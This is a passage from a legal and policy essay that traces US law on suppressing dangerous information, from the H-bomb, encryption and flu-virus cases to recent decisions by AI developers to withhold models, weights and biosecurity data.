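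An AI case would differ from Warren's in ways that help both sides. The hydrogen bomb was a proven weapon, and the government's experts could compare the article with a working design. Officials who fear an AI finding may lack such knowledge and have to guess at both the size and the probability of the harm. But a reader of Morland's article needed the resources of a state to build a bomb, whereas someone who downloads model weights may need only rented computers.

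### Would someone else have found it?

Morland's success was evidence against the order. If a writer with little scientific training could reach the main ideas in about six months, a national weapons laboratory presumably could too. DeVolpi and colleagues add that Soviet scientists had recognised the possibility of a hydrogen bomb without American help. Under Powell's condition in *Nebraska Press*, courts should never issue an order that other people can defeat, as Hansen defeated this one with a letter.

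Warren had anticipated part of this objection. He noted that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a magazine photograph, which few other readers could have done. A secret that one person can work out may still be unknown to others who want it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe a case in which keeping a single measurement secret probably mattered. In 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a result showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists, who had measured the same property incorrectly, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

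The graphite result stayed secret because the few people who knew it cooperated, and because the rival had made an error that publication would have exposed. Neither condition held in 1979. Too many people could reconstruct Morland's ideas, and the lawsuit gave them a reason to try. By May at the latest, the order gave almost no protection against a foreign government, though it stopped a magazine from publishing the ideas for another four months. For AI research, the comparable evidence would be how many other groups are working on the same result and how far behind they are.

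### Restricted data and AI models

The Atomic Energy Act is still in force and may already cover some AI model outputs. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives a user instructions for a nuclear weapon may be communicating restricted data, even if it assembled them entirely from public sources. Their argument follows the government's theory in *The Progressive* that scattered public facts can become secret when someone puts them together. For a closed model, whose developer can filter its answers, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. If users could retrieve such information from published weights, the weights themselves might be restricted data from the moment training encoded the information in them.

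The phrase "reason to believe" is the closest thing to an intent requirement here, and Warren made it easy to satisfy. Knoll and Morland sincerely thought publication would do good, but Warren treated the danger of the information as enough to show that they had reason to expect injury. Wartime trial judges had similarly let juries infer intent from the tendency of a speaker's words. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could reason the same way about AI developers, particularly those that have publicly warned that their models might pose nuclear risks. Under such a rule, the companies most open about the danger would perversely supply the evidence against themselves.

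Zhang and Henderson seem too confident in seeing a high chance of liability. Warren relied on his finding that the article contained vital concepts missing from public sources, which would not be true of an answer that repeats an encyclopedia. A court would also have to decide whether the developer or the user who asked the question had communicated the data. And the Act requires reason to believe that the data *will* be used to cause injury or give a foreign nation an advantage, so knowing that a model might contain something dangerous would not be enough. Courts have had few chances to settle such points because prosecutors avoid these trials, where the evidence could reveal more secrets. Mark and Scher note that even when a leak includes restricted data, prosecutors often charge it under espionage laws instead.

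A developer that wants to obey the law faces a problem similar to the one *The Progressive*'s editors faced. Without access to the secrets, it can't tell whether a model's answer is a real weapon design or nonsense, and if it asks the government, it may learn that it already possesses restricted data. Zhang and Henderson therefore want officials to publish clear thresholds and a procedure for testing models, especially for smaller developers without contacts in government.

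The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information. Pathogen designs, software flaws and cheaper ways to train AI are not restricted data, however dangerous, so the government would need a new statute to treat them as born secret. If a law classified AI research, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint and demand proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

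## 1996 to 2013: Encryption code, crime manuals and a transmissible flu virus

In the early 1990s the US government restricted encryption software as well as nuclear designs. The State Department classed this software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, as a munition, and anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies.

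Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, two short computer programs and, later, plain English instructions. When he asked whether he needed a licence to publish, the State Department said he needed one for all three. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

Snuffle had little use as a weapon. The programs filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything because they lacked an essential component. Bernstein was partly making a political point. The rules covered encryption programs but not hash functions, a common tool that turns any input into a short string, and he wanted to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into an encryption program.

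### Three rulings on code

The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and again in August 1997, after President Clinton had moved the licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, her second order protected anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but she suspended it while the government appealed.

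In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with the district judge. The government argued that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without informing anyone. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that cryptographers use source code as economists use graphs, to state ideas precisely. She also thought the government's argument was too broad, because officials could use it to claim the power to license speech once computers obeyed spoken commands.

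Fletcher struck down the licensing rules mainly because of their procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had ninety days to decide, but no deadline once they referred a case to the president, and no court could review a refusal. The government did not argue that Snuffle posed the direct and immediate peril that Justice Stewart had required in the Pentagon Papers case, so the judges never had to decide how dangerous encryption was. A licensing law for AI research with a precise standard, short deadlines and quick access to a judge would avoid most of Fletcher's objections, though it would still be a prior restraint.

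Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that professors sometimes use code to discuss ideas, but thought most people want encryption code to keep others from reading their data. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional in his own case, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

In September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case and withdrew Fletcher's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999), so the opinion is not settled law. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, the case went back to Patel, and in 2003 she dismissed it because the government was no longer threatening to enforce the rules against Bernstein. Patel's 1997 ruling survives, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls it the leading case on encryption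 and free speech, but a trial court's ruling does not bind other judges.

Peter Junger's case is a sounder precedent, although it decided less. Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said he might need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges said courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rules would reduce them. Because the rules had just changed, the panel left the trial court to decide whether the government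 had met that standard.

The court that did weigh code's value as speech against its function ruled for the restriction. In 1999 Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS on its website. The program, written by a Norwegian teenager and two collaborators, removed the encryption from DVDs so that people could copy the films. Eight film studios sued Corley under a 1998 copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools. Corley said that writing about DeCSS without printing the code would be like writing about a picture without printing the picture.

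In *Universal v Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech even though it needs a computer to run, just as a recipe is speech even though the cook needs an oven. But a person has to read, understand and act on a recipe before it has any effect, whereas DeCSS needed only a click. The court held that the law targeted the program's function, not the information it conveyed, so the government had to show only that the restriction served a substantial interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary. On that standard, the court upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it.

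The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, had considered the objection that DeCSS harms nobody until somebody uses it. He replied that once a program for defeating a security system is on the internet, the only rational assumption is that people will use it. The appeals court quoted with approval his statement that "dissemination itself carries very substantial risk of imminent harm". His reasoning resembles the proximity requirement of 1919. He measured proximity by how few steps remained after publication and how likely strangers were to take them. But he was deciding how strictly to review the law, and did not hold that a government must always prove imminent harm before restricting code.

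Kaplan's reasoning would fit a program that breaks into computers through an unpatched flaw, but not a paper on cheaper training. It gives an odd result for pathogens, because the distinction between speech and function depends on how directly a text produces an effect, not on how bad the effect is. A printed design for a pathogen is a recipe in this sense, so it would have a better claim to full protection than a tool for copying films.

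The order against Corley also came too late to keep DeCSS secret, because hundreds of other websites had posted the program by the time the studios sued. In *Nebraska Press*, the Supreme Court had weighed a gag order's likely failure heavily against it. The copyright law affected research as well as finished tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* reports that Edward Felten, a professor who had defeated protection on digital music, was threatened with liability if he presented his findings. No court ruled on whether the threat had a legal basis.

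### A publisher that admitted intent

Unlike encryption code, a book of instructions does not run on a computer, so a court needs some other reason to hold its publisher responsible. In March 1993 James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The boy's father had hired Perry, hoping to get the $2 million held in trust for the boy. Perry owned *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and had followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting the murders.

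Paladin asked for a ruling that the First Amendment protected it whatever its motives were. For the purpose of that request, it accepted that it had marketed the book partly to criminals, that it had intended and known that they would use the book to plan and commit murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry.

The trial judge applied the imminence test of *Brandenburg* and dismissed the case. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, he noted that Perry killed a year after buying the book and that it contained no command to kill immediately. The dismissal was plainly right if that test governs instructions.

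In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit decided that the *Brandenburg* test did not apply to a murder manual. Judge Michael Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects people who argue for lawbreaking in the abstract, while this book taught readers how to do it. Courts had for years upheld the convictions of people who taught audiences how to file false tax returns, even at political meetings, without asking whether the fraud was imminent. Luttig saw no reason to treat a murder manual better. If the First Amendment protected Paladin, the book's publisher, he wrote, somebody could publish a plan for poisoning a city's water, admit that he wanted readers to carry it out, and go unpunished.

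Luttig accepted that the First Amendment might protect ordinary publishers from liability if they merely foresaw or knew that some reader could misuse the information, because people who address a large and mixed audience could not work under that threat. Paladin had admitted intent, which went far beyond foresight or knowledge. He added that a jury could have inferred the same intent without the admissions, partly from the book's description of itself as an instruction book on murder. Paladin settled in 1999, shortly before the trial, and stopped selling the book.

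A scientist who publishes a dual-use finding is very unlikely to make such admissions, and a journal article does not encourage its readers to kill. The case matters more because, under its reasoning, a publisher who intends to help criminals cannot escape liability by showing that the crime was months away.

### The 1997 report and the statute

Luttig relied in part on a study that the US Department of Justice (1997) had sent to Congress that April. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein had proposed a ban on distributing bomb-making information. Congress dropped the ban and instead asked the attorney general to study how available the information was, whether criminals used it, and what the Constitution would allow.

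Officials found at least fifty publications on making explosives and similar weapons in the Library of Congress and more than 110 texts on a single website. Investigators had recovered such literature from many suspects, and one man in Kansas admitted copying a bomb from a *Reader's Digest* article about the hunt for a murderer. Bombing incidents had risen almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the officials had no data on how much of the rise, if any, was due to published instructions. A manual found in a bomber's house shows that he may have used it but does not establish that he would have failed without it, so the study did not measure what AI researchers call uplift.

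The officials also decided to name the manuals in their own study, reasoning that anyone who wanted a manual could already find one.

The department's lawyers distinguished three legal situations that earlier courts had tended to conflate. A government that punishes advocacy must prove imminence. It need not do so when it punishes someone for helping with a particular crime, since a person who teaches tax fraud in October is guilty even though the false return is not due until April. When it punishes the general publication of true information that the publisher obtained lawfully, it will nearly always lose, even if misuse is foreseeable. The lawyers thought this especially clear for facts that were already public, because punishing one publisher does little good when an encyclopedia prints the same facts.

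Feinstein's draft would have covered anyone who knew that the information would "likely be used" for a crime. Since the publisher of an encyclopedia can foresee that some reader will misuse an article on explosives, the lawyers advised Congress to narrow it. Congress largely followed the advice in 1999. The resulting law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), creates two alternative offences, which the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* summarises:

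- teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence;
- giving such information to a particular person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

A publisher commits the first offence only if they want the crime to happen, but the audience can be anyone. The second offence doesn't require the publisher to want the crime, but it does require an identified recipient. A shopkeeper could be guilty of the second offence for selling a manual to a customer who has just announced a plan to blow up a courthouse, and could lawfully sell the same manual to the next customer. The maximum sentence is twenty years. The legal definition of weapons of mass destruction includes biological weapons, so the statute could already apply to someone who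 posts a pathogen design in the hope of causing an epidemic.

The statute does not require a clear or present danger. Prosecutors need not show that the instructions work, that anyone read them or that an attack was near. Liability depends entirely on the defendant's state of mind, so the statute protects honest scientists well but protects the public less. Justice Department lawyers conceded that a malicious publication is not necessarily more dangerous than the same text published for good reasons. Chafee made much the same point in 1920 with his example of the two editors and the missing aeroplanes.

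Courts have also rarely tested the first offence against publishers who write for the general public. In 2003 Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in California whose website carried a guide to explosives, received a year in prison under 842(p). He had pleaded guilty, so no appeals court examined how a jury should decide what a website's owner wants strangers to do.

### Volokh's three exceptions

Eugene Volokh, a law professor then at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought courts had been deciding such cases without seeing what they had in common. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), he grouped the cases under that name. A chemistry textbook, a newspaper report that identifies a witness, an account of a security flaw and a murder manual can all make a crime easier to commit, and nearly all such material also has lawful uses.

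Volokh doubted that a test of intent could separate harmful publications from the rest. Most publishers know that a few readers will misuse what they print, and hardly any will admit to wanting that. Jurors would have to guess, and would probably guess wrong most often about people whose politics they disliked. The record of wartime juries in 1918 supports his view. He did not think an imminence requirement would work either, because having time to reply to instructions does not stop people from using them.

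He proposed that the government should be able to restrict crime-facilitating information in three situations. In the first, a speaker gives the information to a few people, knowing they are likely to use it criminally. In the second, the information, such as someone's computer password, has almost no lawful use to the public. In the third, the information could help cause extraordinarily serious harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even though it also has lawful uses.

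The first exception resembles the second offence in 842(p). The third is the important one for AI, since it would allow restrictions on a working pathogen design that an innocent scientist publishes for good reasons. It requires neither imminence nor intent. Volokh confines it to the worst harms, so officials could not use it against a paper on lock-picking. But he sets no minimum probability, and almost any virology paper could contribute something to a plague. His exception needs a further condition, such as a requirement that the paper remove most of the difficulty facing a capable attacker. Courts have not adopted his scheme as a whole.

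### Advice to terrorist organisations

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a restriction on speech that neither advocated crime nor taught people how to commit it. Federal law forbids giving "material support" to groups the government has designated as foreign terrorist organisations, and defines support to include training and expert advice. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations.

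Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that Congress could forbid even peaceful help to a terrorist group. He reasoned that such help might free the group's resources for violence and give it legitimacy, and that the group might use negotiations to gain time for new attacks. The government had to prove only that the plaintiffs knew the group was a designated organisation or engaged in terrorism, not that they wanted to further terrorism.

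Roberts cited "imminent harms" as a reason to trust the government's judgment when the evidence was incomplete, but he did not require the government to show that any attack was near. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that nobody had explained how lessons in petitioning the United Nations would lead to violence. He would have read the statute to cover only people who knew or intended that their help would further terrorist acts.

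The decision shows how far the Court will defer to Congress and the executive on national security, but it is a poor precedent for restricting scientific papers. Roberts stressed that the law covered only speech directed to a foreign terrorist group or coordinated with one, and left people free to speak independently. His reasoning would cover a researcher who tutored such a group in using a model, but not one who posted the same lesson publicly, even though the group could read it just as easily.

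### Flu in ferrets

In 2011 two laboratories produced information that might start a pandemic, a danger that none of these earlier cases had involved. The bird flu virus H5N1 had caused fewer than 600 known human infections and killed more than half of those infected, but it hardly ever spread from person to person. Scientists disagreed about whether it could become able to spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin, both with US government funding, tested this in ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do.

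Fouchier's group modified an H5N1 virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could travel through the air between animals in separate cages. Kawaoka's group combined a modified surface protein from H5N1 with the genes of the milder 2009 pandemic virus, creating a hybrid that also spread between ferrets. A handful of mutations were enough in both cases. Ferrets that caught the viruses through the air did not die, a point often missed in early news reports about Fouchier's work.

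The groups had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them. In December 2011 the board announced its unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding on the journals.

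In a joint statement the next month, the members explained that they had weighed the harm full publication might do against its benefits and found the harm greater. They stressed that a pandemic would be an unusually large catastrophe, but did not claim that anyone was about to misuse the work. Their reasoning was closer to the discounted-danger formula than to anything in Holmes or Brandeis, although they gave no figure for the probability of harm.

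The plan soon ran into difficulty because nobody had a workable way to send the missing details to health officials in countries with infected poultry while withholding them from everyone else. Those officials had good reason to see the mutations, because they could then look for them in wild viruses. In February 2012 a meeting of flu experts and officials at the World Health Organization concluded that full publication, after a delay, would serve public health better than partial publication. The participants weighed usefulness and feasibility. They considered imminence only in suggesting that a delay would allow time to reassure the public and review safety.

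The US board met again in late March to consider revised papers, and now voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Members had heard that Fouchier's virus was less deadly in ferrets than they had feared, and had new evidence that knowing the mutations could help with surveillance. They also concluded that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would "immediately enable misuse" endangering public health or national security.

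That phrase is the closest any body in the dispute came to the proximity requirement. It mainly concerned how much work a malicious reader would still have to do, rather than when an attack might happen, so a paper could meet the standard for suppression on the day it appeared even if the attacker waited ten years. The board had abandoned its unanimous December judgment after about three months. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

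*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody has publicly linked either to an attack. That is mildly reassuring, but even if the first recommendation was correct, a very unlikely disaster would probably not have happened by now.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier faced a legal barrier that Kawaoka did not. The Dutch government told him that sending his manuscript to an American journal would count as exporting controlled technology, because European rules cover information needed to produce certain dangerous viruses. He applied for a licence under protest in April 2012 and received it within days. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, then went to court to establish that he had never needed one.

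The rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a Dutch district court held that neither exemption applied. It reasoned that Fouchier had a practical aim, making the virus transmissible through the air, and that he had chosen and combined known methods in a way that produced something new. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding who was right. Fouchier already had his licence, so the court found that Erasmus had nothing left to gain from the case.

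The judges decided whether Fouchier needed permission by asking what kind of information he had and whether an exemption covered it, without having to ask how likely or how near the harm was. Authors can foresee how such categories will apply more easily than they can foresee a court's prediction about danger, and Learned Hand would have valued that, but the categories also cover harmless papers. The licence was also the kind of prior restraint that Fletcher had condemned in *Bernstein*, and a US court would probably have demanded a much stronger justification for it.

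### Control through funding

The US government responded to the dispute mostly by controlling the research it funded. Its March 2012 policy required agencies to review research on fifteen dangerous pathogens and toxins. The policy defined dual-use research of concern as work that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge others could "directly" misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. Like Stewart's "direct", that word excludes long chains of causes, but the definition sets no time limit for the harm and does not require bad intent. If milder measures were not enough, an agency could ask researchers to redact a paper, classify the research or stop funding it.

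In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals before paying for them. By then officials made the main decision when an experiment was proposed rather than when the paper was finished. If reviewers reject an experiment, they have no result to keep secret, and a scientist who loses a grant has a much weaker free speech claim than one whom a court forbids to publish. But reviewers must judge an experiment before anyone has seen its result, and they do not review privately funded work.

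In May 2024, the White House science office issued a broader policy that combined the two systems and covered more pathogens. It took effect on May 6, 2025, a day after President Trump ordered the same office to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order also covered dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Agencies had to end funding for it in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend it in the United States until the new policy was ready. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, and laboratories remained under a suspension whose exact scope officials had not yet defined.

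## 2019 to 2026: What AI researchers and laboratories have held back

The First Amendment restrains governments, so a company doesn't need a court's permission to keep its own results secret. Researchers and their employers have made most of the decisions to withhold AI findings so far, and they could use any criterion they liked. Their choices are therefore good evidence of whether something like the 1919 test would work as a publication policy.

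### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text. OpenAI published a paper about it but released only a small version, with about 124 million weights. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training data and training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

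OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights in May 2019, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases it shared larger versions with outside researchers and looked for misuse. Survey respondents gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the August version's 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

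OpenAI said people *could* misuse GPT-2, not that harm was about to happen. That claim is closer to bad tendency than to clear and present danger, and several strangers would have had to act before anyone was hurt. But releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI a rough check on its prediction, which wartime prosecutors never had. The check was limited because quiet misuse of a weak model is hard to see and is weak evidence of how people would misuse a much stronger one. By 2024 OpenAI was closing the accounts of covert influence operations that used its newer models to write posts. It had predicted the right kind of harm, but about five years too soon. A proximity requirement would have allowed the full release of GPT-2 at once, which in hindsight would have been fine.

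In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model that OpenAI had withheld, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a similar release earlier that summer but dropped it after talking to OpenAI. He did not think GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he thought researchers should get used to holding things back before somebody built a dangerous model. This reason does not count under any version of the clear-and-present-danger test, because the danger lies in a later publication by someone else.

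### The toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, designed drug candidates with AI software that normally avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the company's scientists set the software to favor them instead. In under six hours it generated designs for 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, none of which the scientists made. The designs included the nerve agent VX and many unknown molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic.

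Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues described the experiment in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) but withheld the list of molecules. The US biosecurity board had first wanted the H5N1 papers published in much the same way, without the dangerous details, but withholding was easier here because no health official needed the list. The list comes close to Volokh's category of information with almost no lawful use to the public, whereas the paper's warning was useful to every company with similar software.

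Withholding the list of molecules was justified because almost nothing was lost by keeping it secret, and under Hand's formula a tiny probability of harm is then enough. Proximity would not have justified withholding even the list, since a reader would still have had to choose a molecule, work out how to make it, obtain the ingredients and survive the process. The scientists also admitted that their precaution was weak, because erasing the molecules did not erase the knowledge of how to generate them again, and they had told readers in their paper that this was possible.

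### When publication helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed asking whether publishing a result would help people who want to misuse it more than it would help people trying to prevent misuse. This criterion does not depend on how near the harm is. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. How much it helps defenders depends on how many people would start working on a remedy, whether one exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

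Computer security supplies the main evidence that openness can favour defenders. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace the idea to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They concede that hiding a design makes an attacker's job harder. But they object to relying on secrecy, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a designer who hides a system loses the help of outsiders who might have found the flaw before an attacker did.

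Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the manufacturer about a flaw privately and publish after a delay that allows time for a repair. Papers that describe attacks were once controversial and are now routine at security conferences, though Hall and colleagues note that reviewers also expect them to offer a wider lesson or a fix. Delaying publication is a milder remedy than silence, and Brandeis's opinion in *Whitney* favours milder remedies of this kind.

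Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying the experience of software security to AI without checking whether the same conditions hold. A manufacturer can send a software fix to millions of machines in a day, but no such fix can stop people from believing forged text, and a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute. Their criterion, whether a result helps attackers more than defenders, is more useful to a laboratory than the 1919 test because it includes the benefits of publishing. But it has no threshold for severity, so unless the laboratory adds one, a result that helps attackers slightly more than defenders would fail however trivial the harm.

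### Models that find software flaws

The conditions for coordinated disclosure do hold for software flaws, and developers have applied the same idea to whole models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to about a dozen large technology and finance organisations and some forty others that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. For flaws that were still unrepaired, it published only cryptographic fingerprints of its findings, so that it could later prove what it had known without revealing the flaws in the meantime.

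This is the closest that current practice comes to the proximity requirement. A skilled intruder could have used such a model within days, and the restriction was meant to last only during the repairs. The UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That gives defenders enough time to repair a browser, but probably too little for a hospital that still runs fifteen-year-old software.

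Developers who publish a model's weights cannot choose who uses the model. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the weights by November 4. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. As post-training increased, the model got steadily better at breaking into software. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the public release, the company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

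Moonshot then tested the effect of removing the security material. The model was given the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to write an attack that would let an intruder run any code. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older K3 had scored 33%. The new training had therefore added 57.5 percentage points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the company published the weights.

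*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open weights would help defenders inspect old software that seldom gets a security review. Its criterion is a version of the question that arose over Morland's article, which was whether readers could get the same thing elsewhere.

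The comparison with closed models is too generous. As Baptista notes, a closed model's developer can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and cancel accounts. The developer loses most of that control once strangers have the model's files. A criminal refused by a stronger closed model gains a great deal from a slightly weaker one that he can run himself. A fairer comparison would be with the best model whose weights were already public. On proximity, a model that turns a known flaw into a working attack four times out of five leaves the user very few steps to take, so a laboratory that took the 1919 test seriously might well have kept these weights back. Moonshot's criterion allowed their release because other developers' models were more dangerous still, but Holmes's test has no exception for that.

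The decision may not have been entirely voluntary either. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI tools that generate malicious software.

### Hazardous details in biology

In 2012 the plan to redact the flu papers failed largely because nobody could get the missing details to the people who needed them. In October 2025 a group led by Microsoft scientists published a study in *Science* that offered a solution. They had found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the screening software used by DNA manufacturers missed them. Before publishing, they privately told the manufacturers and the software's makers, and spent months helping them improve the software. The improved version caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. They gave the hazardous data and some of the code to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation based in Geneva, which checks who is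 asking and why before it shares them, so a vaccine researcher with a reason can get details that an anonymous reader can't.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, extends the approach from papers to tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). The framework would sort tools by risk and set standards for checking whether a user is legitimate.

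Some developers have instead tried to keep dangerous abilities out of the model. The makers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the group recovered part of the missing ability by training the published model further on human viruses, which anyone with the data could do. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, complained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers were having to guess which viral data to leave out, because no experts had told them.

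They propose controlling the data before it reaches developers, using five biosecurity data levels. Several of them also proposed these levels in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026).

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the things below; the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed |
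| 2 | How animal viruses cross between species, persist or escape detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | How viruses with pandemic potential could become worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. A new federal Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself, so the government could decide who may see the most hazardous data before anyone circulated it. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with federal grants. Like restricted data in nuclear law, the most hazardous data would be controlled from the start, whoever produced it. But the proposal also includes deadlines and appeals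 to an independent body, safeguards that Judge Fletcher had faulted the encryption rules for lacking.

The levels depend on whether one can reasonably anticipate that a model would learn something dangerous from the data. They require neither bad intent nor imminence, and an epidemic would still be several steps away, since somebody must train the model, produce a design, build the organism and release it. Bloomfield and colleagues rightly criticize older policies for asking scientists what was "reasonably anticipated", which they consider too vague, yet they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They want the Board to replace it with lists of virus families and data types. Until it does, the results of their rule would be about as hard to predict as those of Holmes's.

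One provision takes account of circumstances, as Holmes did in 1919, but it treats an emergency as a reason to lift restrictions rather than impose them. Restrictions would lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because doctors and vaccine makers would need the data quickly. The exception would have to work within days to be of much use, and an outbreak is also when people are most afraid of how the data could be used.

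### Training methods

People can benefit from a better way of training models without building an organism or breaking into a computer, and such methods are also the hardest results to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. A person can remember an insight and take it out of a laboratory, which isn't possible with a model's weights. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that a breakthrough as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak in a conversation at a party.

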